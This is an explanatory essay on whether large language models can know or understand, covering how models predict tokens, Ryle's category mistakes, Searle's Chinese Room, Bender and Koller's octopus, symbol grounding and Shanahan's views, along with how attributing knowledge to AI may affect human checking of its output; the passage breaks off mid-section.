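# Do Large Language Models Know or Understand? The Category-Error Objection and Human Checking of AI-Assisted Work

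## What a category error is, and what is claimed about language models

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies build chat assistants on such models, and users readily describe an assistant as they would a colleague, saying that it knows the capital of Austria, understood the question, or thinks the contract is invalid. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, date the surge of such talk to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, after which people began debating what the models understand, believe, and even desire.

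Some philosophers and scientists call it a category error to say that a language model knows or understands something. They hold that a model is not the kind of thing that can know or understand, which is a stronger claim than that models make mistakes or know less than they seem to. Many also warn that people who treat a model as a knower stop checking what it produces. Evidence for this warning, which is about how people behave, need not support the objection about the nature of knowledge and of models, or vice versa.

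### How a language model produces an answer

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model converts each number into a vector, a long list of values that can encode possible meanings of the token. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where an operation called attention adjusts each vector based on the earlier text. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the passage.

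After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Given "The capital of Austria is", it might put nearly all of the probability on "Vienna". Software around the model then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this step hundreds of times to produce a long answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution that a model has learned with a particular sample from it. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so a single reply is a poor guide to anything one might call the model's knowledge.

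The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually came next. The penalty for each prediction is

loss = −log p(next token | preceding tokens).

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the right token gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. An optimisation procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the average penalty. The formula has no term for truth, so a true sentence gets a low penalty only to the extent that people tended to write it. Critics emphasise this. Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple objective can produce complicated mechanisms, just as selection for survival and reproduction led to animals that defend territory and form social bonds. Neither point is enough to establish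 what a trained model contains.

Pretraining produces the bare model, a network that assigns probabilities to the next token. Developers then train it on example requests paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. Some models are also trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, stresses that this further training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so the result is not a neutral core with a removable filter on top. The weights stay fixed once training ends, and the model does not keep learning from its conversations.

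People use assistant systems, which combine a trained model with instructions, stored documents, search and other tools. The surrounding software can treat part of the model's output as a command, run a database query, and paste the result into the text that the model continues. Such tools can make a large difference. GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model was still predicting tokens, but a fact in an assistant's answer may come from the weights, from the conversation so far, or from a page that the software has just fetched. The sentence "it knows that the flight is late" could describe any of these cases.

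### Ryle's category mistake

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the category mistake its name. In *Descartes' myth*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) describes a visitor who tours the colleges and libraries of Oxford and then asks where the University is. The visitor has taken the University for one more building, when it is the institution to which the buildings belong. Ryle also describes someone who watches a cricket match, learns what the batsmen, bowlers and fielders do, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. These mistakes differ from an ordinary factual error, such as taking a birch for an elm, a comparison from The Philosophers' Magazine. Ryle's target was the doctrine, which he traced to Descartes, that a person consists of a body plus a second, immaterial thing called a mind. He thought this doctrine was a larger version of the visitor's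 mistake.

Clear category mistakes are easy to recognise but hard to define. "The number two is blue" is strange in a way that "2 + 2 = 5" is not, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, the usual definitions fail to capture the difference. A dictionary might define a category mistake as giving something a quality that one can properly assign only to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", then "two is odd" counts as a category mistake, because only odd numbers are odd, but the sentence is merely false. If "properly" means "grammatically", then "the boys eats" counts as one too, though it is only ungrammatical. Defining category mistakes as grammatical sentences without meaning assumes that they are meaningless, which is disputed.

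Ryle held that such sentences are meaningless, and in the 1940s and 1950s most philosophers agreed. Quine dissented, dismissing the view as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". One good reason to doubt it is that "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" makes sense, which is hard to explain if the toothbrush part is meaningless. Other philosophers say that category mistakes have meaning but are neither true nor false, or that they are false and also inappropriate to assert. Another account treats them as failures of presupposition. "The king of France is bald" presupposes that France has a king, and "two is green" similarly presupposes that two has a colour. This explains why "the number two isn't green" sounds just as odd as the original, while "if numbers have colours, then the number two is green" does not.

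On at least one version of the presupposition account, whether a sentence sounds odd depends on what the speakers take for granted. "The priest is pregnant" sounds odd to people who assume that all priests are men, but not to people who know of women priests. Plenty of people hear nothing odd in "ChatGPT knows French". The sentence could still be false or a category error. Ryle thought that talk of mind and body had sounded fine for three centuries despite resting on such an error. But anyone who calls "ChatGPT knows French" a category error cannot rely on how it sounds. They have to name something that knowing requires and show that a language model is not the sort of thing that could have it.

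They also have to reckon with the way words stretch. A mathematician who announces that polynomials, like numbers, can be prime is extending a term, and nobody accuses her of talking nonsense. Ryle himself allowed for this. He thought that most expressions shift their logical type from one context to another while keeping a family likeness, "different inflections of the same root", in a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*. So "know", said of a model, could be a mistake, or it could be a new inflection of an old word. (Ryle took "know" to describe dispositions to behave in certain ways, which makes him an uncertain ally for today's objectors.)

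### False, unproven, or inapplicable

Someone who refuses to accept "the model knows that Vienna is the capital of Austria" may have any of three verdicts in mind.

They may think the sentence is false, meaning that the model could in principle have known this but does not, perhaps because its answers flip when the question changes slightly. People who deny that a model has a capacity because it failed tests usually mean this, and they assume that passing the tests would have been evidence that it had the capacity.

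Some people may think it unproven that language models understand. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that there are reasons for scepticism but that it is premature to dismiss the possibility. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) also treats the question as one to investigate, and points out that people have asked the same questions about animals and infants.

Or they may think that the predicate does not apply, so that the model is neither knowing nor ignorant. This is the category-error verdict. David Leslie comes close to it in a remark quoted by Keller and Eisenmann, that language models "lack the basic capacities for intersubjectivity, semantics and ontology". The verdicts differ most in what would change them. A better model could overturn "false" and better evidence could overturn "unproven", but only an argument about the concept of knowledge, or a machine of a different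 kind, could overturn "inapplicable".

The claim that a model is neither knowing nor ignorant can lead to a contradiction, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson's argument against propositions without a truth value shows. Suppose that "the model knows that p" expresses a proposition that is neither true nor false. A proposition is true if and only if things are as it states, and false if and only if they are not. Since this proposition is not true, the model does not know that p. Since it is not false, it is not the case that the model does not know that p, which contradicts the first result. An objector can avoid the contradiction by denying that the sentence expresses a proposition at all, or by rejecting one of the two principles about truth and falsity.

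An easier way to make the category-error verdict consistent is to distinguish "ignorant" from "does not know". A stone does not know the capital of Austria, but nobody would call it ignorant, because only something that could have known can be ignorant. On this reading, "the model does not know" is true but misleading, since it suggests that the model might have known. The drawback is that the category-error verdict now looks like a special case of saying that "the model knows that p" is false. It differs from other cases in its reason, which is that the model is incapable of knowing any p.

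### Knowledge and understanding

Whether a language model could know anything depends on what knowledge requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* sets out the traditional analysis, on which a subject knows a proposition exactly when the proposition is true, the subject believes it, and the subject is justified in believing it.

Nobody knows that Hillary Clinton won the 2016 election, because she lost it. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. A man who feels certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

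The three conditions do not seem to be enough. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770, imagined travellers who see a mirage that looks like water and, when they reach the spot, happen to find water under a rock. Their belief was true and they had good grounds for it, but they were lucky. Many philosophers have tried to repair the analysis, but no repair has won general agreement. Reliabilists focus on the process that formed the belief. The simplest version, given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, is that S knows that p if and only if p is true, S believes it, and a reliable process formed the belief. A reliable process is roughly one that yields mostly true beliefs.

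The truth condition on knowledge poses no special difficulty for models, and researchers can measure how reliably a system answers questions of a given kind. The belief condition is harder, because the analysis requires full belief, which is something like a commitment that p is so, and it is controversial whether any current AI system has such states. Reliabilism therefore helps the defender of machine knowledge less than it first appears to, since the reliable process still has to produce beliefs.

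There may also be a weaker sense of "know". A teacher who is asked how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria might just count those who answer "Vienna". A model would count as knowing it in this sense. Most philosophers who accept the weaker sense think there is also a stronger one, which is what the objectors mean.

Understanding differs from knowledge. A person can know that it is raining while knowing almost nothing else about rain. Understanding involves grasping how things depend on one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021). A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before and work out what will happen if a part changes. Many philosophers therefore tie understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

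A number of philosophers argue that knowledge and understanding can each occur without the other. Suppose a reliable source tells you that the moon's gravity causes the tides. You now know why the tides rise and fall, but you may have no idea how the moon's pull produces them. For the reverse case, suppose that faulty wiring burned down your house, and by luck you consult the only available source that would tell you so. All the others would have given you a plausible but false explanation. Pritchard (2014), in *Knowledge and understanding*, holds that someone can understand something without having the relevant knowledge, and he has used the house fire as an example. On his view, you understand why the house burned, but you could too easily have been misled to know why. Others, including Stephen Grimm, reply that understanding is a kind of knowledge, so the tides are the safer example.

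For machines, there is a further distinction between treating test performance as understanding itself and treating it only as evidence of understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) compares two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of measurements. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. EQUATION gets 76% of a test right and LOOK-UP gets 83%, because the formula ignores air resistance. If performance on the test constitutes understanding, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who treats the test only as evidence can still say that EQUATION understands them better, since it represents how distance depends on time and can therefore make predictions for times missing from the table.

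Chen and colleagues do not choose between such accounts, and they note further disputes over whether understanding needs the right causal history or conscious experience. Freeborn (2026) defends a specific account in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. He holds that a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable prediction. He argues that current deep learning systems often meet this standard, though in a "fractured" way that falls short of scientific understanding. Lin argues that models have a good deal of functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack the embodied, experiential kind that people have. An objector could accept all of Freeborn's empirical claims and still reply that the property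 he defines is not understanding.

### The practical argument

Nobody would warn the public about a purely verbal slip. The warning rests on an argument that runs, in outline:

1. It is a mistake to say or believe that language models know or understand things.
2. People who say or believe it check the models' output less carefully than they otherwise would.
3. Therefore these mistaken attributions weaken human oversight of AI-assisted work.

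The terms for this come from the study of people working with machines. Reliance means acting on a system's output. Over-reliance is acting on output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. Disengagement goes further than automation bias, because the person has stopped evaluating the output before using it.

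The argument is most persuasive when applied to the expectations that the word "understands" creates. A high score on the bar exam is decent evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because in people the score tends to go along with knowledge, experience and ability. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, scored in the top 10%. Chen and colleagues warn that the same inference may not hold for such a system, and that trust based on it could be misplaced. A client who hears that an AI assistant "understands contract law" may assume that it would notice a missing clause, as a competent lawyer would, and so not look for one.

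Premise 1 is a philosophical claim and premise 2 a psychological one, and either could be true while the other is false. Correctly attributing knowledge can make people complacent. A junior accountant who rightly believes that her senior partner knows the tax code may accept the partner's arithmetic without checking it, and so miss an error. If models turned out to know things, people might check them even less. A mistaken attribution can be harmless. Programmers say that the compiler "thinks" a variable is an integer, and then they read the code and fix it. Automation bias can also occur without any attribution. A driver can follow a navigation device down a closed road without supposing that it knows anything.

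So the loss of oversight does not depend on premise 1, because if attributions make people careless, they do so whether or not they are correct. Premise 1 does affect the remedy. People can drop mistaken attributions without losing accuracy, but if the attributions are correct, dropping them means giving up a true belief to avoid its side effects, and it would be better to work on people's checking habits directly.

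The short form of the argument also leaves out a necessary condition, since reduced checking weakens oversight only when it falls below what the system's error rate and the stakes call for. Nobody re-derives every figure from a calculator, and it is sensible to check a dependable system less than an erratic one. Premise 2 also makes a causal claim, which a correlation would not establish. Someone who has had a hundred good answers from an assistant may start saying that it "knows its stuff" and may also stop checking, with the good answers causing both. A survey that found such talk and reduced checking together would therefore not show that the talk caused people to check less.

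Distrust also has drawbacks. In a 2024 randomised trial that Lin describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The physicians may have rejected good advice, though the scores alone cannot show that. Lin emphasises how the work was organised. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the physician and the model made separate assessments, which the model then combined. Nobody had to decide beforehand whether the model understood medicine. Accuracy rose to between 82 and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

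## Searle's room and Bender and Koller's octopus: symbols without meaning

Objectors most often argue that knowing requires meaning, which a language model could not have. They hold that a model manipulates symbols without any link to what the symbols are about, so it cannot know or understand what its own sentences state. The best-known argument of this kind predates ChatGPT by more than forty years.

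### The Chinese Room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but readers conclude that he didn't. The program could give such answers too, because it stored a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers said that it literally understood the stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) called their view strong AI, which holds that running the right program is enough to give a computer a mind.

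Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself, locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. The rules identify symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call his replies answers. In time, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories, while he doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones.

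The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the argument to two premises. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. So strong AI is false. In 1984 Searle gave a more general version:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, meaning that they deal with symbols only by their form.
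2. Minds have semantics, meaning that their states have content.
3. Syntax neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore running a program does not suffice for having a mind.

The room is meant to support premise 3. David Chalmers attacks the argument with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax does not suffice for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe does not suffice for making a cake. The parody fails because following a recipe is a physical process, and Chalmers thinks Searle's argument fails for the same reason, since running a program is a physical process too. Searle's partial answer was that the same program could run on water pipes, so if some piece of hardware does produce understanding, the program is not what produces it.

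Searle meant the argument to cover every program, not only Schank's. Nobody writes a language model's rules by hand, but running the model is still arithmetic that a person could do on paper. At one operation per second and roughly two operations per weight, a person running a small model of 8 billion weights would need about 500 years to produce a single token. Steven Pinker thinks such slowness misleads people. He borrows an example from Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does make waves, but they are too slow to see. Pinker thinks Searle has similarly slowed computation down until nobody recognises it as understanding.

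### The systems reply and the robot reply

The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system, with its rulebook, scratch paper and stock of symbols, understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. Nothing in the system would then lie outside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Searle added that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, his own stomach would understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

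Several philosophers deny that the man would become the system by memorising the rules. David Cole points out that if people outside asked, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be Searle's and would reflect none of his memories or opinions. If anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle. This blocks the step from "Searle doesn't understand" to "nothing here understands", on which Searle's argument depends, though it does not show that the room contains a second mind.

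Proponents of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, and propose giving it a camera, wheels and arms. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out make the robot move, but he doesn't know this and is still only matching shapes. Jerry Fodor replied that a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. He argued that a man passing notes inside the robot's head is the wrong connection, which does not show that every connection would fail, though he admitted that nobody knew which ones were right. Margaret Boden went further and accused Searle himself of a category mistake. She argued that people understand English, while their brains only make this possible. Since the man in the robot plays the part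 of its brain, she concluded that Searle had put understanding at the wrong level.

Searle's conclusion is weaker than the category-error verdict. He thought a machine could obviously think, since human beings are machines that think. He even allowed that a digital computer could think, because brains can be described as running programs. He denied only that anything could understand solely by running the right program. Elsewhere in the article, he wrote that a computer's understanding is zero and that adding machines are "not in that line of business". To get from "the program is not enough" to "zero", he needs the further premise that the computer has nothing relevant besides its program. His argument shows that "the model understands Chinese" is false only if we grant that premise; otherwise, the sentence is just unproven.

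### The octopus

Searle allowed his room to give perfect answers. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, expected a system that learns only from text to give itself away. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a title that abbreviates "natural language understanding", begin with definitions. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. Meaning is a relation,

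M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. Understanding is getting from e to i. Intents concern things outside language: someone who says "Open the window!" wants something done to a window. A system that trains on text alone sees many instances of e and never an i, so it has no way to learn which goes with which.

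Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but he is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. He then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's experiences with it. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B used to answer messages like this with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well accept the reply, because she supplies its meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks she has. Bender and Koller predict that O will fail, because useful advice requires a mapping from words to actual sticks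 and bears.

Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that learned only by predicting text. None of its five completions would have helped. One advised punching the bear with a stick and then running to the store. They also gave it the prompt "Three plus five equals". Four completions continued with seven, six, ten and five, and the fifth turned into a conversation. They concluded that this sum was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM".

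### How the prediction has fared

The prediction about arithmetic soon looked wrong. Keller and Eisenmann cite work in which GPT-3, the next model in the series, solved mathematics problems of the kind found in school exams, and by 2025 language models had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT readily explains the difference between a hamburger and the word "hamburger". *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that models passed in experiments that used a persona prompt. Bender and Koller had said that a system trained on form alone would fail a "sufficiently sensitive" version of that test, so they could still ask for a harder one. But today's assistants easily handle the bear and the sum, which Bender and Koller chose as examples of what such a system could not do.

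Bender and Koller's best defence is that today's assistants did not learn from form alone, since developers also train them on human ratings and often on images. Bender and Koller exempted such cases in advance, allowing that a system might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from reading-comprehension data that marks how passages relate. They also accepted that the unit tests in public Java code, which pair inputs with correct outputs, could provide partial grounding, but only to a learner whose developers had equipped it to recognise them. The defence is fair, but it leaves the octopus with little bearing on the systems people use. It also makes "pure form" hard to find, because ordinary web text is full of worked sums and questions followed by answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether a model can exploit these without being specially equipped to do so.

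The octopus has also encountered far less text than a language model. It has overheard two people chatting, whereas a model has processed survival guides and many accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people keep wanting to say new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. Their reply assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorise, but Keller and Eisenmann point to a growing number of studies in which models generalise beyond their training data.

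Some language model errors resemble those the octopus would make. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the subject must say what that person believes is inside. When a researcher made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person could not see the popcorn. Later work found that many such errors came from gaps in what the models had learned about the world, and that stating what transparency implies removed many of them. A creature that had only read about transparent bags might well need that reminder. However, GPT-3.5 is an old model, and an error that can be fixed by adding one sentence is weak evidence that language models are unable in principle to understand.

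Bender, Gebru and colleagues gave this line of criticism its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). A "stochastic parrot" strings words together according to how probably they occur together, with no regard to what they mean. "Stochastic" is accurate as a description of how software picks each token. "Parrot" suggests repetition, and that is where critics attack: *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) offers evidence of abstraction from tasks resembling invented languages.

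Bender and Koller conclude from their definition of meaning, without needing a test, that a pure text predictor does not understand. On their view, the claim that it understands is false rather than inapplicable, because systems of this general kind can have or lack meaning: one with the right additional data could learn it.

### Grounding at second hand

The octopus example illustrates what Stevan Harnad in 1990 called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols that a system handles by formal rules get connected to the things they stand for. Someone who knows no Chinese could not learn the language from a Chinese dictionary, since every definition would only lead to more Chinese. Yet language models do remarkably well with text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that they do so by getting round the problem without solving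 it. The people who wrote the training text had already connected their words to the world, by seeing and handling things and by answering to one another for what they said. Their sentences therefore contain patterns that reflect the world, and a model can exploit these patterns with no such contact of its own, learning that people say Paris is the capital of France rather than learning that it is.

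They put this in the language of category theory, though the central condition needs only sets. Let h be a person's situation, including what the person wants to find out. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideal reader could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set that the person reads off the model's output. The model is sound in that situation if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

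and otherwise it is hallucinating. This is not the same as saying something untrue. When the payment company Klarna's support chatbot correctly answers a question about Python programming, the answer counts as a failure, because nothing in the company's support material backs it.

In their diagram, an arrow for experience runs from people to the world, but none runs from the model. The diagram only illustrates this difference, so the case depends on the accompanying argument. Floridi and colleagues hold that camera images, robot sensor readings and web search results are all further representations, which the model processes as it does text. They say that even in a 2025 experiment, which located parts of a vision-language model that link words to matching scenes, the model linked one set of representations to another. But human vision also starts from signals, which the retina sends to the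 brain. If a retina's signals can ground a word and a camera's cannot, something else must make the difference. Floridi and colleagues appeal to lived experience and to taking responsibility for one's claims. Those may well be what matters, but then the objection is no longer that models learned from text.

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière are more hopeful. They suggest that training on human feedback could give a model's internal states the function of tracking the world, and that pretraining alone might do so in limited domains. Floridi and colleagues reply that this tracking would still depend on human authors' contact with the world. That is true, but much of what people know about distant places also depends on other people's contact with those places.

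Floridi and colleagues conclude that present models are not knowers, so their verdict is "false". They do not claim that the word "know" could never apply to a machine, because they consider it philosophically contentious whether a much richer coupling of sensors and movement could one day ground a machine's symbols. They also appeal to Ockham's razor, saying that nobody should credit a system with understanding if statistical pattern-matching explains its behaviour, but this argument by itself supports only the verdict "unproven".

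### Missing intentions and ersatz meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences language models produce themselves lack meaning. In their view, a sentence has a meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable intentions, and language models have none.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the word "bat". Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. Her intention fixed the word's meaning, even though the obvious reading was the equipment. They extend this to unambiguous words, since any string of sounds could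 belong to infinitely many possible languages and a speaker's attitudes must settle which conventions are in force. These attitudes can be unconscious, as long as the thought behind Sita's sentence contains her concept of the animal and explains why she spoke.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model couldn't have implicit attitudes like these, because tokenisers cut up text by frequency and ignore units of meaning, and training rewards only the prediction of tokens. They add that the same architecture can process proteins or brain scans, and that nothing in its vectors indicates that they now stand for language. They also say that "bat" gets the same vector whether the writer meant the animal or the club, but this is true only when the token enters the model, before attention adjusts the vector to the context. An internal state that separates the two senses and helps to produce the output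 is at least the beginning of what Hattiangadi and Schoubye ask for. Research on models' internal representations is needed to determine whether they have enough of this.

They can reply that any set of vectors can be interpreted in many ways. But so can any pattern of firing neurons, and something still makes Sita's concept a concept of bats. If it is her past contact with bats, or with people who talk about them, the dispute is again about grounding.

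Even if outputs mean nothing, they can seem meaningful because readers supply the meaning. Suppose an ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like the sentence about the bat. Sita can read it, but only by pretending that a competent English speaker wrote it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call meaning that rests on such a pretence *ersatz meaning*, and they think chatbot users supply it all the time. For example, someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot's output is that a bat can. There is no fact about which kind of bat the output refers to, but the user picks the animal because only that reading answers the question. The user can gain knowledge this way, although on this view nobody has told them anything. The comparison with the ant leaves out how dependable the pretence is with a chatbot, which, unlike the ant, would also answer the next question.

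If the argument succeeds, "The model said something false" comes close to a category error, because the model expressed no proposition that could be false. The argument does not extend to "The model knows that bats can fly", because meaningless output does not rule out knowledge. A dog can know where its bowl is without ever producing a meaningful sentence. The claim that models lack intentions also rests on how developers currently build and train them, which could change.

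### Borrowed reference and conceptual roles

Externalists about meaning hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to language models through the case of Lucy, who has never heard of Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her only belief about him is false, since the proof was Gödel's. Yet when she repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano, because she picked up the name from people who use it for him. A language model also gets the name from text written by people who used it for him, so its "Peano" may refer to him too.

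Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name's reference takes an intention to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think any such intention must be very slight and see no clear argument that a model could not have it. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever do not require the intention at all. They hold that a name in a system's output can refer to the dominant causal source of the information the system received with that name in training. This gives odd results for common names. If most of the training text about "Muhammad" concerns the boxer, a bank's chatbot that tells another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

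Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare models to photocopiers. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the machine intends nothing, and a model's output might likewise derive meaning from its training text, provided that the process is sensitive to whether text is intelligible. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model is sensitive only to statistics. If people spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings, and the statistics of their writing stayed exactly the same, the model would learn the same weights. But people write largely to report how things are, so it is hard to see how the statistics could stay the same if the words meant quite different things.

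Even if the externalists are right that a model's words can refer to things, that does not show that the model knows about those things. Lucy refers to Peano while knowing next to nothing about him, and a model could do the same.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply with conceptual role theory, on which a word gets its meaning from the part its associated concept plays in reasoning. To mean *and* by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B". A model that follows this pattern would mean *and* too, even without contact with the world. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic AND-gate has the same structure and means nothing by it. They argue that the pattern counts as conjunction only if A and B already express propositions, and they deny that this is true in models. Floridi and colleagues add that people's conceptual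 roles themselves rest on perception and social practice.

The AND-gate is a weak comparison for a whole language. A gate has one pattern with two inputs, and almost anything could serve as those inputs. A model links "bat" to "wing", "cave", "insect" and thousands of other words, each with its own links, and far fewer things in the world could fit such a network. More than one candidate may still fit, so a defender of conceptual roles has to explain either what rules out the others or why it doesn't matter that some remain.

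## Shanahan's question: does the model know, or the system built around it?

We can ask whether "know" is the right word for what a language model does without settling the dispute about meaning. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, does so in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). In his example, someone gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", and it continues with "Neil Armstrong". According to Shanahan, the person has really asked which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in a vast body of public text, rather than who first walked on the Moon.

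Shanahan adds two more prompts. A sentence about where Frodo Baggins returned after the ring was destroyed continues with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" continues with "little star". Armstrong's walk on the Moon is a fact about the world, Frodo's return is a fact about a novel, and "little star" is only a fact about the words of a rhyme. In all three cases, the model produces a likely continuation.

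### What the paper says about knowing

Shanahan then imagines Alice, who asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it is Burundi. She asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. A bare model might not have answered, because a question followed directly by its answer is not an especially common pattern in text. BOT's software therefore places hidden text before Alice's question. This text introduces a conversation between a user and a knowledgeable assistant and includes two sample questions and answers. The model then continues the script.

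Shanahan writes that a bare model does not really know anything, because underneath it only predicts sequences. He allows that it might know which words tend to follow others. But he distinguishes knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and calls confusing the two "a profound category mistake". Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that anyone could know.

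Shanahan says that BOT, the whole system, "does not properly speaking have beliefs", but he thinks it makes sense to suggest that it might: "There is no category error here." So he treats the claim that BOT has beliefs as false, but such a claim about the bare model as closer to inapplicable, because he compares the model to an encyclopedia, which contains knowledge without knowing anything.

The nursery rhyme shows that the two kinds of knowledge differ, but a system could still have both. A historian guessing the next words of the Moon sentence would use her knowledge of the Moon landings. Shanahan considers whether training might have produced something similar in a model. He answers that a bare model, whatever mechanisms it contains, cannot check its words against anything outside itself or test them in any other way, such as by finding out whether other speakers agree. Bob, by contrast,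 can look at a map and find out that he was wrong. This difference is a better reason to deny that a bare model knows things than the fact that it predicts sequences.

Many readers took Shanahan's original paper to mean that chatbots merely predict tokens and so cannot have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects this reading and regrets some of his wording. Following Wittgenstein, he asks when it is appropriate to use a word. He thinks "belief" fits best in situations like one where a person is asked whether a pot is full, walks over, looks inside and reports back. A chatbot that only exchanges text cannot do that. He thinks the word needs fewer caveats as developers give systems more ways to find things out and act.

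### What each addition changes

The first addition is feedback training, which Shanahan thinks makes little difference. He imagines a divisive politician called Boris Frump. Before feedback training, a model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an insult. Afterwards it might continue with "well-known politician", because the training favours likely words that raters would approve of.

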